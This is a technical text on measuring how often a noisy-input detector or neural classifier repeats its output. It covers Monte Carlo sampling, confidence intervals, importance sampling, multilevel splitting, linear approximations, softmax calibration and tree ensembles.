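As a function of s, this is a normal distribution centred on x₀ with variance σ², so noisy copies of x₀ made with that variance are distributed like the possible scenes. Running the detector on these copies gives the probability that its output would be positive for the noise-free scene. For a reading of 0.1, that probability is Φ(0.1/0.1) = 0.841. It describes the detector's output, whether or not that output is correct.

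A repeat reading x′ adds fresh noise to the unknown scene. Its distance from x₀ has two independent parts, x′ − x₀ = (s − x₀) + new noise, and each has variance σ². Together they have variance 2σ², so the probability that the repeat is positive is

P(x′ ≥ 0 | x₀ = 0.1) = Φ(0.1/(0.1·√2)) = Φ(0.707) = 0.760

This probability is the output frequency averaged over the scenes that could have produced the reading. Some of those scenes lie less than 0.1 from the boundary, or beyond it, and they lower the average more than the safer scenes raise it.

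Researchers who study repeat experiments use the same doubling. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* uses a flat prior, so the true effect is distributed around the original estimate with that study's variance. The variance of the predicted repeat result is the sum of both studies' variances, plus a term for real differences between the studies. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* connects the doubled variance with Killeen's replication probability, the chance that a repeat study finds an effect in the same direction. This probability is 0.760 for an estimate one standard error from zero. The paper gives 0.995 for a finding of the RECOVERY trial with a p-value of 0.0002.

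In practice, scenes are rarely spread evenly. In the population introduced earlier, scenes have the value 0.1 or −0.1. If both are equally common, a reading of 0.1 comes from the positive scene with probability 0.88, and the probability of a positive repeat is 0.76. If only one scene in ten is positive, these probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.47. A smoke-detection camera mostly records hillsides without smoke, so a flat prior would make its alarms look more repeatable than they are. Past data can provide a better prior. *How large should the next study be?* estimates the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios in advance and uses it to calculate the chance of successfully repeating a study from the Cochrane database.

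Scher and Trügler had something close to such data for a network that predicts fog at Graz airport. Its inputs come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that gives a best guess and ten alternative versions for every hour. Scher and Trügler centred the noise on the best guess and took its spread, including the correlations between weather variables, from the alternatives. The alternatives indicate what the actual weather might have been, so this is the variance-σ² calculation. It estimates the probability that the network would have classified the actual weather the same way as the best guess.

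They found no hour for which the output was more likely to change than not, which they call interesting. Part of the reason may be geometrical. If the boundary is straight and the noise is symmetric, at least half of the noisy copies must fall on the same side as the centre. That share can fall below half only if the boundary is curved or there is a second one nearby.

For images, a flat prior is a poor assumption even if positive and negative scenes are equally common, because it treats a grainy scene as just as likely as a smooth one. Adding noise to a reading that is already noisy also makes the total noise's standard deviation 41% too large, as noted earlier. Adding noise with twice the variance makes it 73% too large. A detector that reacts to grain might behave differently on these noisier copies.

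Estimating the scene first and then adding noise once is safer. The average of n independent readings has variance σ²/n around the scene, so with a flat prior the next reading has variance σ²(1 + 1/n) around the average. If four readings average 0.1, the probability that the next one is positive is 0.81. With 100 readings, it is 0.840.

### Which stated probability to compare

The output frequency q(s) is defined for a scene s, so the stated probability to compare it with is f(s), the score at the same clean scene. At slope 50, f(s) is 0.99 and q(s) is 0.84, so the detector is overconfident about its own output.

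A detector trained on noisy images may respond oddly to a clean one, so the median score over many noisy readings is a useful substitute for the clean image's score. In the running example the two scores are equal, because half of the readings lie above the scene value and the sigmoid preserves order.

The mean score is a poor choice for comparison with the output frequency. At slope 50 the mean score is 0.83 and the output frequency is 0.84, so the detector would appear to state its output frequency accurately. But it reports more than 0.9 on 71% of readings and less than 0.1 on another 7%. Steeper slopes bring the mean score closer to the output frequency while making individual scores more extreme, so this comparison would favor overconfident detectors.

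Someone who sees only a single reading's score, f(x₀), should compare it with the probability that a repeat of that reading is positive. Both depend on x₀, whereas q(s) stays fixed from reading to reading. With a flat prior, the repeat probability is Φ(x₀/(σ√2)), and the sigmoid closest to it has a slope of 17/√2, or about 12. At a reading of 0.1, a detector with slope 12 gives a probability of 0.77, and the repeat probability is 0.76.

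A detector with slope 17 matches the output frequency of a known scene, and one with slope 12 matches the chance that a single reading repeats, so no detector can do both. Label calibration required a third slope, 20, for the balanced population of two scene values. A report that a detector "matches its output frequency" has to state whether the noise was centred on a scene or on a reading.

### Noise shared between frames

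The integral gives the frequency over independent draws of noise, but successive video frames often share part of their noise. For example, they share the sensor's fixed pattern, which Imatest calls spatial noise. With a fixed camera and a still scene, this pattern shifts every reading in the same direction. Video compression can have a similar effect when it copies an area from one frame to the next.

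Suppose half of the noise variance in the running example is shared by all frames in a recording and half is drawn fresh for each frame. Over many separate recordings, the output frequency is still 0.841. Within a recording, it depends on the shared part. The detector is positive on 66% of frames if that part is one standard deviation below zero, at −0.071, and on 99% if it is one standard deviation above. A long recording from one camera would give a precise estimate of the frequency for that recording, but the estimate might never come near 0.841.

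Rules that combine frames are affected much more. Consider an alarm that sounds if any frame is positive:

| Frames | Miss rate, independent noise | Miss rate, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | about 0.5% |

Shared noise also makes outputs look more consistent. Two frames agree 81% of the time instead of 73%, although the detector and the total noise are unchanged.

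Noise common to both frames also changes the prediction from a single reading, because it cancels in x′ − x₀. If a fraction ρ of the variance is shared, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 that is σ², and a reading of 0.1 is followed by a positive frame with probability 0.841 instead of 0.760. An engineer can measure this variance directly by subtracting one frame of a still scene from the next. The prediction uses the spread of that difference, without the division by √2 that gives the noise of a single frame.

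## Estimating the output frequency by Monte Carlo sampling

The integral for the output frequency is easy to compute in the one-dimensional example, where the positive readings are those above 0. For a neural network, engineers estimate the integral by simulating many readings of one scene and calculating the fraction of outputs that are positive. This is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average from random draws.

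### The procedure

1. Fix the scene s, the noise model and the threshold t.
2. Draw n independent samples of noise and use each one to make a reading of the scene. For a camera, add the noise to the raw values and then process the image as the camera would.
3. Run the detector on all n readings.
4. Count the k readings with a score of at least t.
5. Report k/n, together with an interval that shows the sampling error.

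Saving the scores as well as the count makes it possible to calculate the mean score and the output frequency at any other threshold from the same run. Two detectors should also run on the same simulated readings. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors with slopes 5 and 50 give the same output on every reading, so their estimates would be equal. With a separate set of 1,000 readings for each detector, the estimates would typically differ by about 0.016 by chance.

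### The sampling error

Each output counts as 1 with probability q and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q). For independent draws the variances add, and the count k has variance nq(1 − q). Dividing k by n divides the variance by n², which gives the standard error:

SE = √(q(1 − q)/n)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. For large n, about 95% of estimates lie within 1.96 standard errors of q.

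*Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (Pujol, Bevillacqua et al., 2025) uses this formula for the error bars on the detection rate of a gunshot detector mounted on military vehicles. At one noise level, a denoising network raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.75. That rate averages over many different shots, so it isn't an output frequency. A rate of 0.75 could mean that every shot has a 75% chance of detection, or that the system always detects three-quarters of the shots and never detects the rest. Each shot also appears with three different noise recordings, so the trials aren't fully independent and the true error is probably larger than the formula gives.

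The same problem arises when simulated readings share noise. Suppose each sensor has its own bias, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an engineer simulates 100 readings from each of 10 sensors to estimate the average output frequency over all sensors. The formula gives a standard error of 0.012 for 1,000 draws, but the actual standard error is about 0.04 because the draws include only 10 independent biases.

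The normal approximation behind the factor of 1.96 fails when k is 0 or n, because the estimated standard error is then 0, as if the output were impossible or certain. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of q at which k or more positives would occur with a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. If k is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k is n, the upper limit is 1. The interval contains the true frequency in at least 95% of runs for any n. For example, if all five repeat photographs give a positive output, the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.

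Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size before anyone knows q. The probability that k/n misses q by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(40)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 draws. The normal approximation requires 9,604 draws in the worst case, q = 0.5, and about 5,100 at q = 0.841. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for every q without approximation.

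Even the larger number of draws is practical for many networks. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran 5 million draws in about an hour on an image classifier with roughly 2 million parameters. At that speed, 18,445 draws take about 13 seconds. Testing many scenes takes much more computation, however, since 1,000 draws for each of 100,000 scenes make 100 million runs.

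### How many draws the running example needs

Suppose 1,000 draws with a scene value of 0.1 and a noise of 0.1 give 841 positives. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.817 to 0.863. The slope-5 detector's stated probability of 0.62 and the slope-50 detector's 0.99 lie far outside this interval. The slope-17 detector's 0.85 lies inside it, so these draws give no evidence against that probability.

The stated probability of 0.85 is still slightly off. To four decimals, it is 0.8455, while the output frequency is 0.8413. At about 30,000 draws, the interval's half-width equals this gap of 0.0042, so the interval excludes 0.8455 in only about half of all runs. Excluding it in 80% of runs takes about 60,000 draws.

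The tester should fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the interval excludes the stated probability will reject a correct probability in more than 5% of cases.

Such precision is rarely useful. If the true noise is 2% larger than the model assumes, the output frequency drops to 0.837, a bigger change than the gap between 0.8455 and 0.8413. The interval covers only the error from using a finite number of draws, so after a few thousand draws, measuring the noise is usually more useful than taking more draws.

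### Rare outputs

If 10,000 draws contain no positives, the output frequency could still be above zero. If the true frequency is q, the probability of drawing no positives is (1 − q)^10,000, which is 5% when q is about 0.0003. This value of q is the one-sided 95% upper limit. For n draws with no positives, the limit is roughly 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 0.012 for the same 10,000 draws because it doesn't account for the small variance of rare outputs.

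A limit of 0.0003 may not be low enough for an alarm. A network of 1,000 cameras that each take one frame per second produces 86.4 million readings a day. A false-alarm frequency of 0.0003 would mean about 26,000 false alarms a day, and a frequency of one in a million would mean about 86.

Measuring a small frequency q requires a standard error that is small compared with q. The relative error is √((1 − q)/(nq)), or about 1/√(nq), where nq is the expected number of positives. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 positives. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering failures, stating that a probability near 10^(−r) requires 10^(r+2) draws. A probability of one in a million therefore requires 100 million draws.

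### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the readings from a different distribution, under which positive outputs are common, and then corrects for the change.

1. Choose a distribution h(x) that puts many readings in the positive region.
2. Draw n readings from h and run the detector on them.
3. Give each reading the weight p(x|s)/h(x), its density under the real noise divided by its density under h.
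4. Add up the weights of the positive readings and divide by n.

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes the weight as the correction for sampling from a changed distribution. If h makes a reading a thousand times too common, that reading counts as a thousandth of a positive. Averaging over h cancels the density h and leaves the original integral for q(s).

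Suppose the scene value in the running example is −0.475. The output should be negative, and it is positive only when the noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of 1.02 in a million. If h has the same width as the noise distribution but is centred on the boundary at 0, half of the draws are positive. A reading exactly on the boundary has a weight of about 0.0000126, and the weight decreases further into the positive region. About 540 draws give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs 100 million for the same accuracy.

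*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used both methods to estimate how often an earth slope with randomly varying soil would fail. Plain sampling produced one failure in 1,000 simulations, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.00003 to 0.0056. Importance sampling with 300 simulations gave 0.00091, with a much narrower interval of 0.00065 to 0.0012. Fitting a smooth curve to the ordinary results and extrapolating to failure gave 0.0024, about 2.7 times the importance-sampling value. Importance sampling with a different method of stability analysis gave 0.00011, with an interval of 0.00007 to 0.00015. Both importance-sampling intervals are fairly narrow and don't overlap, because neither includes the error of the physical model.

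The estimate is correct on average wherever h is centred, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the detector with the scene at −0.475 also gives a positive output for readings below −0.95, which are equally far from the scene on the other side. The true frequency is then 2.03 in a million. Draws centred on 0 almost never fall below −0.95, so almost every run would give half the true frequency with a small standard error. Making the noise wider instead of moving its centre helps here, but *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) warns that a larger standard deviation doesn't always make failures more frequent. For example, if positive outputs occur only in a narrow band of readings, wider noise can push readings past it. The paper's method is designed for problems with several separate failure regions, which adaptive importance sampling often fails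 to cover.

For a neural network, we must also find where to centre h. The cross-entropy method, which *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) builds on, does this gradually, adjusting h to a failure region that is easy to reach and then to rarer ones until it reaches the real one. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which search for a small input change that alters the output, to guide the sampling towards vulnerable inputs. Its estimates were accurate on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle inputs as large as those in ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*,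 by Bai, Huang and colleagues, extends importance sampling to random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare output through a series of more common events. Webb and colleagues adapted the method, which dates back to 1951, to neural networks. It requires a measure of how close a reading is to a positive output, such as the logit of the score minus the logit of the threshold, a difference that reaches 0 when the output changes.

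1. Draw N readings from the noise model and compute this quantity for each.
2. Set a level that only the top 10% of the readings reach, or 0 if that is lower.
3. Record the fraction of readings that reach the level, and discard the others.
4. Copy the surviving readings at random until there are N again.
5. Move every copy by a series of small random steps. Accept or reject each step so that the readings keep following the noise model, and reject any step that takes a reading below the level.
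6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is 0, and multiply all the recorded fractions.

For the scene at −0.475, the readings at the successive levels are about −0.35, −0.24, −0.17, −0.10, −0.05 and 0. Each level cuts the frequency to about a tenth of its previous value, so the six fractions multiply to about one in a million. With 10,000 readings at each level, each fraction has a relative error of 3%. These errors combine to about 7% if the random steps mix the copies well.

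The steps in between take most of the computation. Webb and colleagues used a setting of 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per copy, so each round of moves takes 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a frequency of one in a million then takes about 50 million runs, which isn't much better than plain sampling. But the number of runs grows only with the number of levels, so one in a trillion takes about 110 million runs, compared with 100 trillion for plain sampling.

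Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that, of 500 statements about this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no failure for 8 of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172, and usually took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for the 328 statements that couldn't fail. The two methods agreed closely where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

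If the true frequency is zero, the level never reaches 0 and the procedure never ends. The user therefore chooses a smallest frequency of interest, and the algorithm stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below that minimum. A result of zero doesn't prove that the true frequency is below the minimum, because all the copies may descend from readings near one part of the boundary while the failures lie elsewhere. Webb and colleagues also found that keeping more than step 2's 10% of the readings at each level biased their estimates for the rarer failures.

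Structural engineers use the same idea, which they call subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to the way it divides a rare event into nested, more frequent ones, and lists versions that add importance sampling. For detectors, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a hypothesis test. They call a network robust around an input if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level, and they prove guarantees that hold for finite samples. The test needed few runs on large networks. It suits a requirement such as "fewer than one false alarm in a million readings", because the engineer only needs to know whether the frequency is above or below the limit.

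### Whether the number of inputs matters

The standard error of the estimated frequency, √(q(1 − q)/n), doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 draws per point, the number Scher and Trügler used, it is at most 0.005 whether the detector has two inputs or a million. They nevertheless write that Monte Carlo sampling suits only inputs with few dimensions, arguing that exploring the whole area around a point in a high-dimensional space would take an enormous number of samples.

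Their argument would be right for a grid, where ten values for each of 32 inputs make 10³² combinations, but an average can be estimated without covering the whole input space, just as an opinion poll can estimate a vote share without finding every kind of voter. Each simulated reading is drawn at random from the population of readings, and its output is either positive or negative. Webb and colleagues ran plain sampling on colour images of 3,072 numbers each, and the results agreed with splitting where failures were common enough to count.

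Describing the noise becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. A normal distribution for ten weather variables has 55 variances and covariances. For a million pixels it has about 500 billion, too many to measure one by one. A camera simulation avoids this problem because physics determines most of the noise's structure, and the Poisson–Gaussian model has only two parameters before processing. Scher and Trügler had no such model for their fog predictor, and the ten alternative versions of the weather they used are too few to estimate 55 numbers reliably. If the covariances are computed around the average of the ten, at least one combination of the variables appears to have no noise, and drawing more samples from the resulting distribution would not reveal the mistake.

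High dimensions also make rare outputs harder to find. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly, which is a result of how the weights vary. Suppose h makes the noise 10% wider in every input. With one input, the weights hardly vary. With 1,000 independent inputs, the variations multiply until a few draws carry almost all the weight, and averaging over all the draws takes about 4 million times as many draws as plain sampling. Moving the centre of h in one direction doesn't cause this, because the weight depends only on how far a reading lies along that direction. If the boundary is nearly flat, the 540 draws of the earlier example would be enough with any number of inputs, once someone has found the nearest point on the boundary.

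Finding that point requires a search, which does become harder with more inputs. Splitting has a similar difficulty, since Webb and colleagues needed more random steps for CIFAR-10 images than for MNIST images, which have about a quarter as many inputs. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) addresses high-dimensional problems where the model provides no gradient to direct the search. Its method first samples from a distribution concentrated near the failures, then estimates the constant needed to correct the result.

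The frequency of a rare output also depends on the noise model far more than that of a common one. If the noise in the running example is 10% larger than assumed, the output frequency for the scene at 0.1 falls only from 0.84 to 0.82, but for the scene at −0.475 it rises from about 1 in a million to nearly 8 in a million. If the noise is instead as assumed except for occasional glitches, in which one reading in 10,000 has three times the normal noise, the frequency for the second scene rises to nearly 7 in a million. An engineer who measured the noise from 100 frames would almost certainly have seen no glitch. Before relying on a rare-event estimate, the engineer should check the extreme values of the real noise in a much longer recording.

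### The metrology guides

The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), a standard reference in metrology, combines the standard deviations of a calculation's inputs into a standard deviation for the result. Its Supplement 1, published in 2008, uses Monte Carlo sampling instead. The user gives each input a probability distribution, draws from the distributions many times, and runs the calculation on every draw. The results show the whole distribution of the output. The output-frequency procedure uses the same method, with a detector as the calculation.

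The GUM was written for quantities such as lengths and temperatures. A classifier's output is a category, which has no mean or standard deviation. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the companion to the GUM, calls such a category a nominal property and states that "measurement" doesn't apply to it. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both documents to classifiers. In this framework, the complete statement of uncertainty lists a probability for every class.

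They advise reporting the whole list of class frequencies instead of a single figure. Suppose a classifier with six classes outputs its most likely class on half of the noisy readings. The other half may be spread evenly over the remaining five classes, or one of those classes may be the output on 46% of the readings. The top class has the same frequency in both cases, but a user who must plan for the second most likely output needs to know which case applies. With two classes the problem doesn't arise, because q determines both probabilities.

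Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction: errors in the training data, classes that the inputs can't fully separate, the choice of model, the model's fitted parameters, and measurement error in the new input. The output-frequency procedure samples only the measurement error and holds everything else fixed, so its result is one component in their framework. A class probability that included all five sources would measure how likely the object is to belong to that class, and it could be far from 0 or 1 even if the detector's output never changed.

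In one of their case studies, the classifier identifies land cover from satellite images. They represented uncertainty about atmospheric haze with 25 simulated versions of each of 189,142 pixels. This was enough for their purpose, which was to include measurement error in the classifier's probabilities, but a single pixel's output frequency estimated from 25 versions would have a standard error of up to 0.1. In the other study, which detects irregular heart rhythms from more than 100,000 segments of pulse recordings, they left out input noise because modelling it explicitly would have required too much computation.

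The part of the GUM on conformity assessment is closer to the detector problem. There, an inspector compares a measured quantity, such as the mercury in a water sample, with a limit and calculates the probability that the true value is acceptable. The earlier calculation, which gave 0.841 for a reading of 0.1 using a flat prior, is of this kind. Bilson and colleagues point out that this part of the GUM assumes a fixed rule and no training, so it can't cover all the uncertainty of a learned classifier. The output-frequency procedure also treats the detector as a fixed rule, but that is enough to estimate how often this particular detector would repeat its output.

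## Formulas that replace most of the sampling

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many scenes to test. For a linear detector, a formula gives the exact output frequency without sampling. The same formula often comes close for a neural network, because a network behaves almost linearly over a small enough range of noise.

### Linear detectors

A linear detector multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant to get its logit. The margin c is the logit at the scene minus the logit of the threshold, so the output is positive when the margin is at least 0. Noise changes the margin by a weighted sum of the noise in all the inputs. If that noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the sum is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The probability that the margin stays above 0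 follows from the formula used earlier for the running example, with the threshold now included in c:

q(s) = Φ(c / (σ‖w‖))

The number of inputs doesn't matter, because the output depends only on this one sum. If the noise is correlated or differs between inputs, its covariance matrix C replaces σ²:

q(s) = Φ(c / √(wᵀCw))

When two neighbouring pixels each have a noise of 0.1 and the margin is 0.2, a detector that adds the pixels and one that subtracts them both have an output frequency of 0.92 if the noise is independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, as it can after demosaicing, the frequency falls to 0.88 for the detector that adds and rises to 0.98 for the one that subtracts, because subtraction cancels the shared noise.

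Han and colleagues show that with very many inputs, the formula also holds for independent noise that isn't normal, as long as a few inputs don't dominate the sum. The formula is less accurate for rare outputs. For example, if a detector adds the photon counts of 100 pixels that each receive one photon on average, the normal formula and the exact Poisson distribution both give a probability of about 0.17 that the total reaches 110. For a total of at least 148, the normal formula gives a probability of 1.0 in a million, but the exact value is 4.3 in a million.

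### Several classes

A classifier with several classes outputs class t when t has the highest logit. For each other class i, the margin c_i is the logit of t minus the logit of i, and the vector u_i is the weights of t minus the weights of i. The logit of t exceeds that of i with probability Φ(c_i/(σ‖u_i‖)), but we can't simply multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the classifier outputs t, because the same noise affects all the margins.

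Suppose two rivals are each one standard deviation behind t. Subtracting both chances of being overtaken from 1 gives 0.683, which is too low because it double-counts the readings where both rivals overtake t. If the two margins vary independently, the output frequency is 0.708. With a correlation of 0.5, which occurs when the three classes have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, it is 0.745. If the margins always move together, it is 0.841.

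The general formula of Han and colleagues uses the multivariate normal distribution function, which gives the probability that several correlated normal variables are all below given limits. The limit for rival i is c_i/(σ‖u_i‖), and the correlation between rivals i and j is the cosine of the angle between u_i and u_j. This function usually has no closed form, so software estimates it by sampling. That sampling doesn't run the network, and it has only one dimension per rival, which means nine dimensions for CIFAR-10 images instead of 3,072.

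### Networks with curved boundaries

Using the formula for a neural network requires replacing each margin with a linear function. The Taylor estimator uses the tangent at the input, so c_i is the network's margin there and u_i is the margin's gradient. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator adds noise to the input several times and averages the margins and gradients of the noisy copies. With enough copies, this gives the linear function that best fits the margin over the range of the noise.

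Consider an alarm with 100 inputs that is positive for anything unlike the normal background. The noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin at the scene is 0.1 and its gradient has length 1, so the Taylor estimate is Φ(1) = 0.84. Now suppose the boundary is slightly curved, which adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared noise values to the margin. The sum has 100 terms that average 0.01, so it is close to 1 on almost every draw, and nearly every reading gains about 0.05. This raises the true output frequency to about 0.93. The MMSE estimator with many copies also gives 0.93, because the average margin of the copies is 0.15.

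For a quadratic boundary between two classes, Han and colleagues bound the Taylor estimator's error by a constant times σλ_max/‖u‖, where λ_max is the greatest curvature in any direction. The bound for the MMSE estimator replaces λ_max with the greatest curvature minus the average curvature. Both estimators improve as the noise shrinks. The MMSE estimator corrects for curvature that is equal in all directions, as in the example, but not for curvature concentrated in a few directions.

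The bounds show what makes the estimators fail, but the actual error can exceed them. The proof leaves out a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. In the example, the stated Taylor bound is 0.02, while the actual error is 0.09. For more than two classes, the bound multiplies one term for each rival class, so a single straight boundary would make it zero however curved the others were. The terms should be added instead, because an error at one boundary is enough to make the estimate wrong.

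Both estimators fail where the gradient is zero. Suppose a detector is positive only for readings between −0.1 and 0.1, with a margin of 0.01 − x². If the scene value is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output frequency is 0.68. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the Taylor formula divides by zero and gives a frequency of 1. Averaged over the noise, the margin and the gradient are both zero, so the MMSE result depends on which noisy copies were drawn.

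Small errors also matter more for rare outputs. If a linear approximation overstates c/(σ‖u‖) by 10%, an output frequency of 0.84 becomes 0.86, but a frequency of one in a million becomes less than one in ten million. For rare outputs, the gradient is better used only to choose where importance sampling draws its samples.

### Accuracy and speed

Han and colleagues tested the estimators on four sets of small images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The classifiers were linear models, small convolutional networks, vision transformers and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. The noise was independent and equally large in every pixel, so the results show how well the formulas approximate sampling, but they don't show how often a camera's noise would change an output.

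Plain sampling needed about 10,000 draws per image for its estimates to stabilize, and these estimates served as the reference. The MMSE estimator came closest to the reference, the Taylor estimator was nearly as close, and both were more accurate at low noise. Both also stayed accurate at higher noise for networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients, because such networks are closer to linear around each image. The strongest penalty lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 94% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

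These are the times for 50 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet18:

| Estimator | Draws per image | CPU, unbatched | GPU, unbatched | GPU, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s | 2 s |

Han and colleagues write that the Taylor and MMSE estimators are 35 and 17 times faster than plain sampling. Those figures match the batched times in their appendix but not the unbatched times in their main table, which give speedups of about 600 and 200 times on the GPU. The batched times are the fairer comparison because a GPU can easily process many draws together. At 0.7 seconds per image, plain sampling is practical for a few thousand images, and the formulas become useful for larger collections or larger networks.

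Five draws may also be too few for the MMSE estimator. Han and colleagues judged from separate convergence tests that 5 to 10 were enough, but the accuracy comparison used 500. Their judgment may be true for images far from any boundary. In the alarm example, five draws leave a standard error of 0.045 in the average margin, so the estimate typically lies between 0.85 and 0.97. Pairing each draw of noise with its negative cancels most of this error, and a single pair is then accurate to about 0.01.

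### Why softmax is a poor substitute

A softmax score costs one run of the network, so it would be convenient if it estimated the output frequency. The two have a similar form. To avoid the multivariate normal function, Han and colleagues approximate it by

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−z_i))

where z_i = c_i/(σ‖u_i‖) is the margin over rival i in units of noise. The softmax score of class t is the same expression with the plain margins c_i in place of z_i. If the classifier is linear and every u_i has the same length k, dividing the logits by a temperature of T = σk makes the softmax score equal to this approximation.

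Even in that case, softmax equals the approximation, not the output frequency. With one rival one standard deviation behind, the expression gives 0.73, while the output frequency is 0.84. Multiplying z_i by 1.7, as in the running example, raises the expression to 0.85. Han and colleagues derived the approximation for large margins and perpendicular boundaries, though they found it followed the normal function well on CIFAR-10.

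A softmax score depends on neither the noise level nor the gradient. A temperature chosen for one noise level can correct for the noise but not for gradients that differ between images. Suppose two images both have a margin of 2 over the only other class, and so a score of 0.88, but their gradients have lengths 10 and 40. With a noise of 0.1, their output frequencies are 0.98 and 0.69, and no single temperature gives both.

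For an ordinary ResNet18, Han and colleagues found little correlation between softmax scores and output frequencies. The correlation was higher for networks trained with the gradient penalty, but still mild.

They also tested whether stable images look different from unstable ones. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 25 images with the highest MMSE estimates and the 25 with the lowest, 500 in all. They trained a small network on 90% of these to tell the two groups apart, and it was right on 92% of the rest. When they chose the groups by softmax score instead, a network of the same design was right on only 58%. That result is consistent with guessing, which would get 50%, because there were only 50 test images and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 43% to 72%. On CIFAR-100, the networks were right on 74% with the MMSE groups and 55% with the softmax groups.

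The comparison shows that stability has visible causes that softmax scores don't reflect, though it doesn't measure how accurately either number estimates the output frequency. Images with low output frequencies tended to have dull colours and objects that blended into the background. Stability also varied by class, with frogs much more stable than aeroplanes. Han and colleagues expected stability to correlate with accuracy, but found that it didn't.

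### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a fixed value, so its decision regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) calculates the probability that a noisy reading falls in each box and adds up the probabilities of boxes with the same output. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is exact apart from small numerical errors.

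Suppose an alarm sounds if the temperature is above 60 °C and the smoke density is above 0.3. If both scene values are one standard deviation above their limits and the noise is independent, the output frequency is 0.841² = 0.71. If either condition is enough, the frequency is 1 − 0.159² = 0.97.

Averaging the trees' separate output frequencies can give the wrong answer for a random forest. Suppose three trees vote by majority and each is positive on 84% of readings. If they all test the same input against the same limit, the forest is also positive on 84%. If they test three independent inputs, it is positive on 93%. Schweimer and Scher therefore merge the limits from all the trees into one grid and run the whole forest once for each box. They do the same for XGBoost, a method that builds each tree to correct the ones before it.

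The number of boxes grows quickly. Schweimer and Scher tested a forest of five small trees on ten digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. Depending on the image, they had to add up between 5,736 and 48,128 boxes with the same output as the image, which took 2.5 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Ignoring boxes outside the region that contains 99% of the noise reduced the time to between 1 and 99 seconds. This shortcut can change the result by at most one percentage point, and in a test on 15 iris flowers it changed only the fifth decimal place. A single tree doesn't need the grid, because each of its leaves is already a box, and a tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, however many inputs it has.

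Schweimer and Scher also compared their results with a million random draws per image, using single trees with up to 100 inputs. The results differed from the third decimal place onward. A million draws from a few shallow trees probably takes seconds, so for most forests sampling is easier, and the exact method is more useful as a check on it. The exact method requires a noise distribution that can be converted to a normal one. Schweimer and Scher tried general-purpose numerical integration for other distributions, but the results were often unstable.

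### Passing the noise through the layers

Another approach calculates how the noise changes as it passes through a network. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, start with the mean and covariance of the inputs and update them at each layer. The update is exact for the linear part of a layer. For the activation function that follows, they assume normally distributed inputs, which is only an approximation after the first hidden layer. If the final logit has mean m and variance v, the classifier gives the positive output with a frequency of about Φ(m/√v) at a threshold of 0.5.

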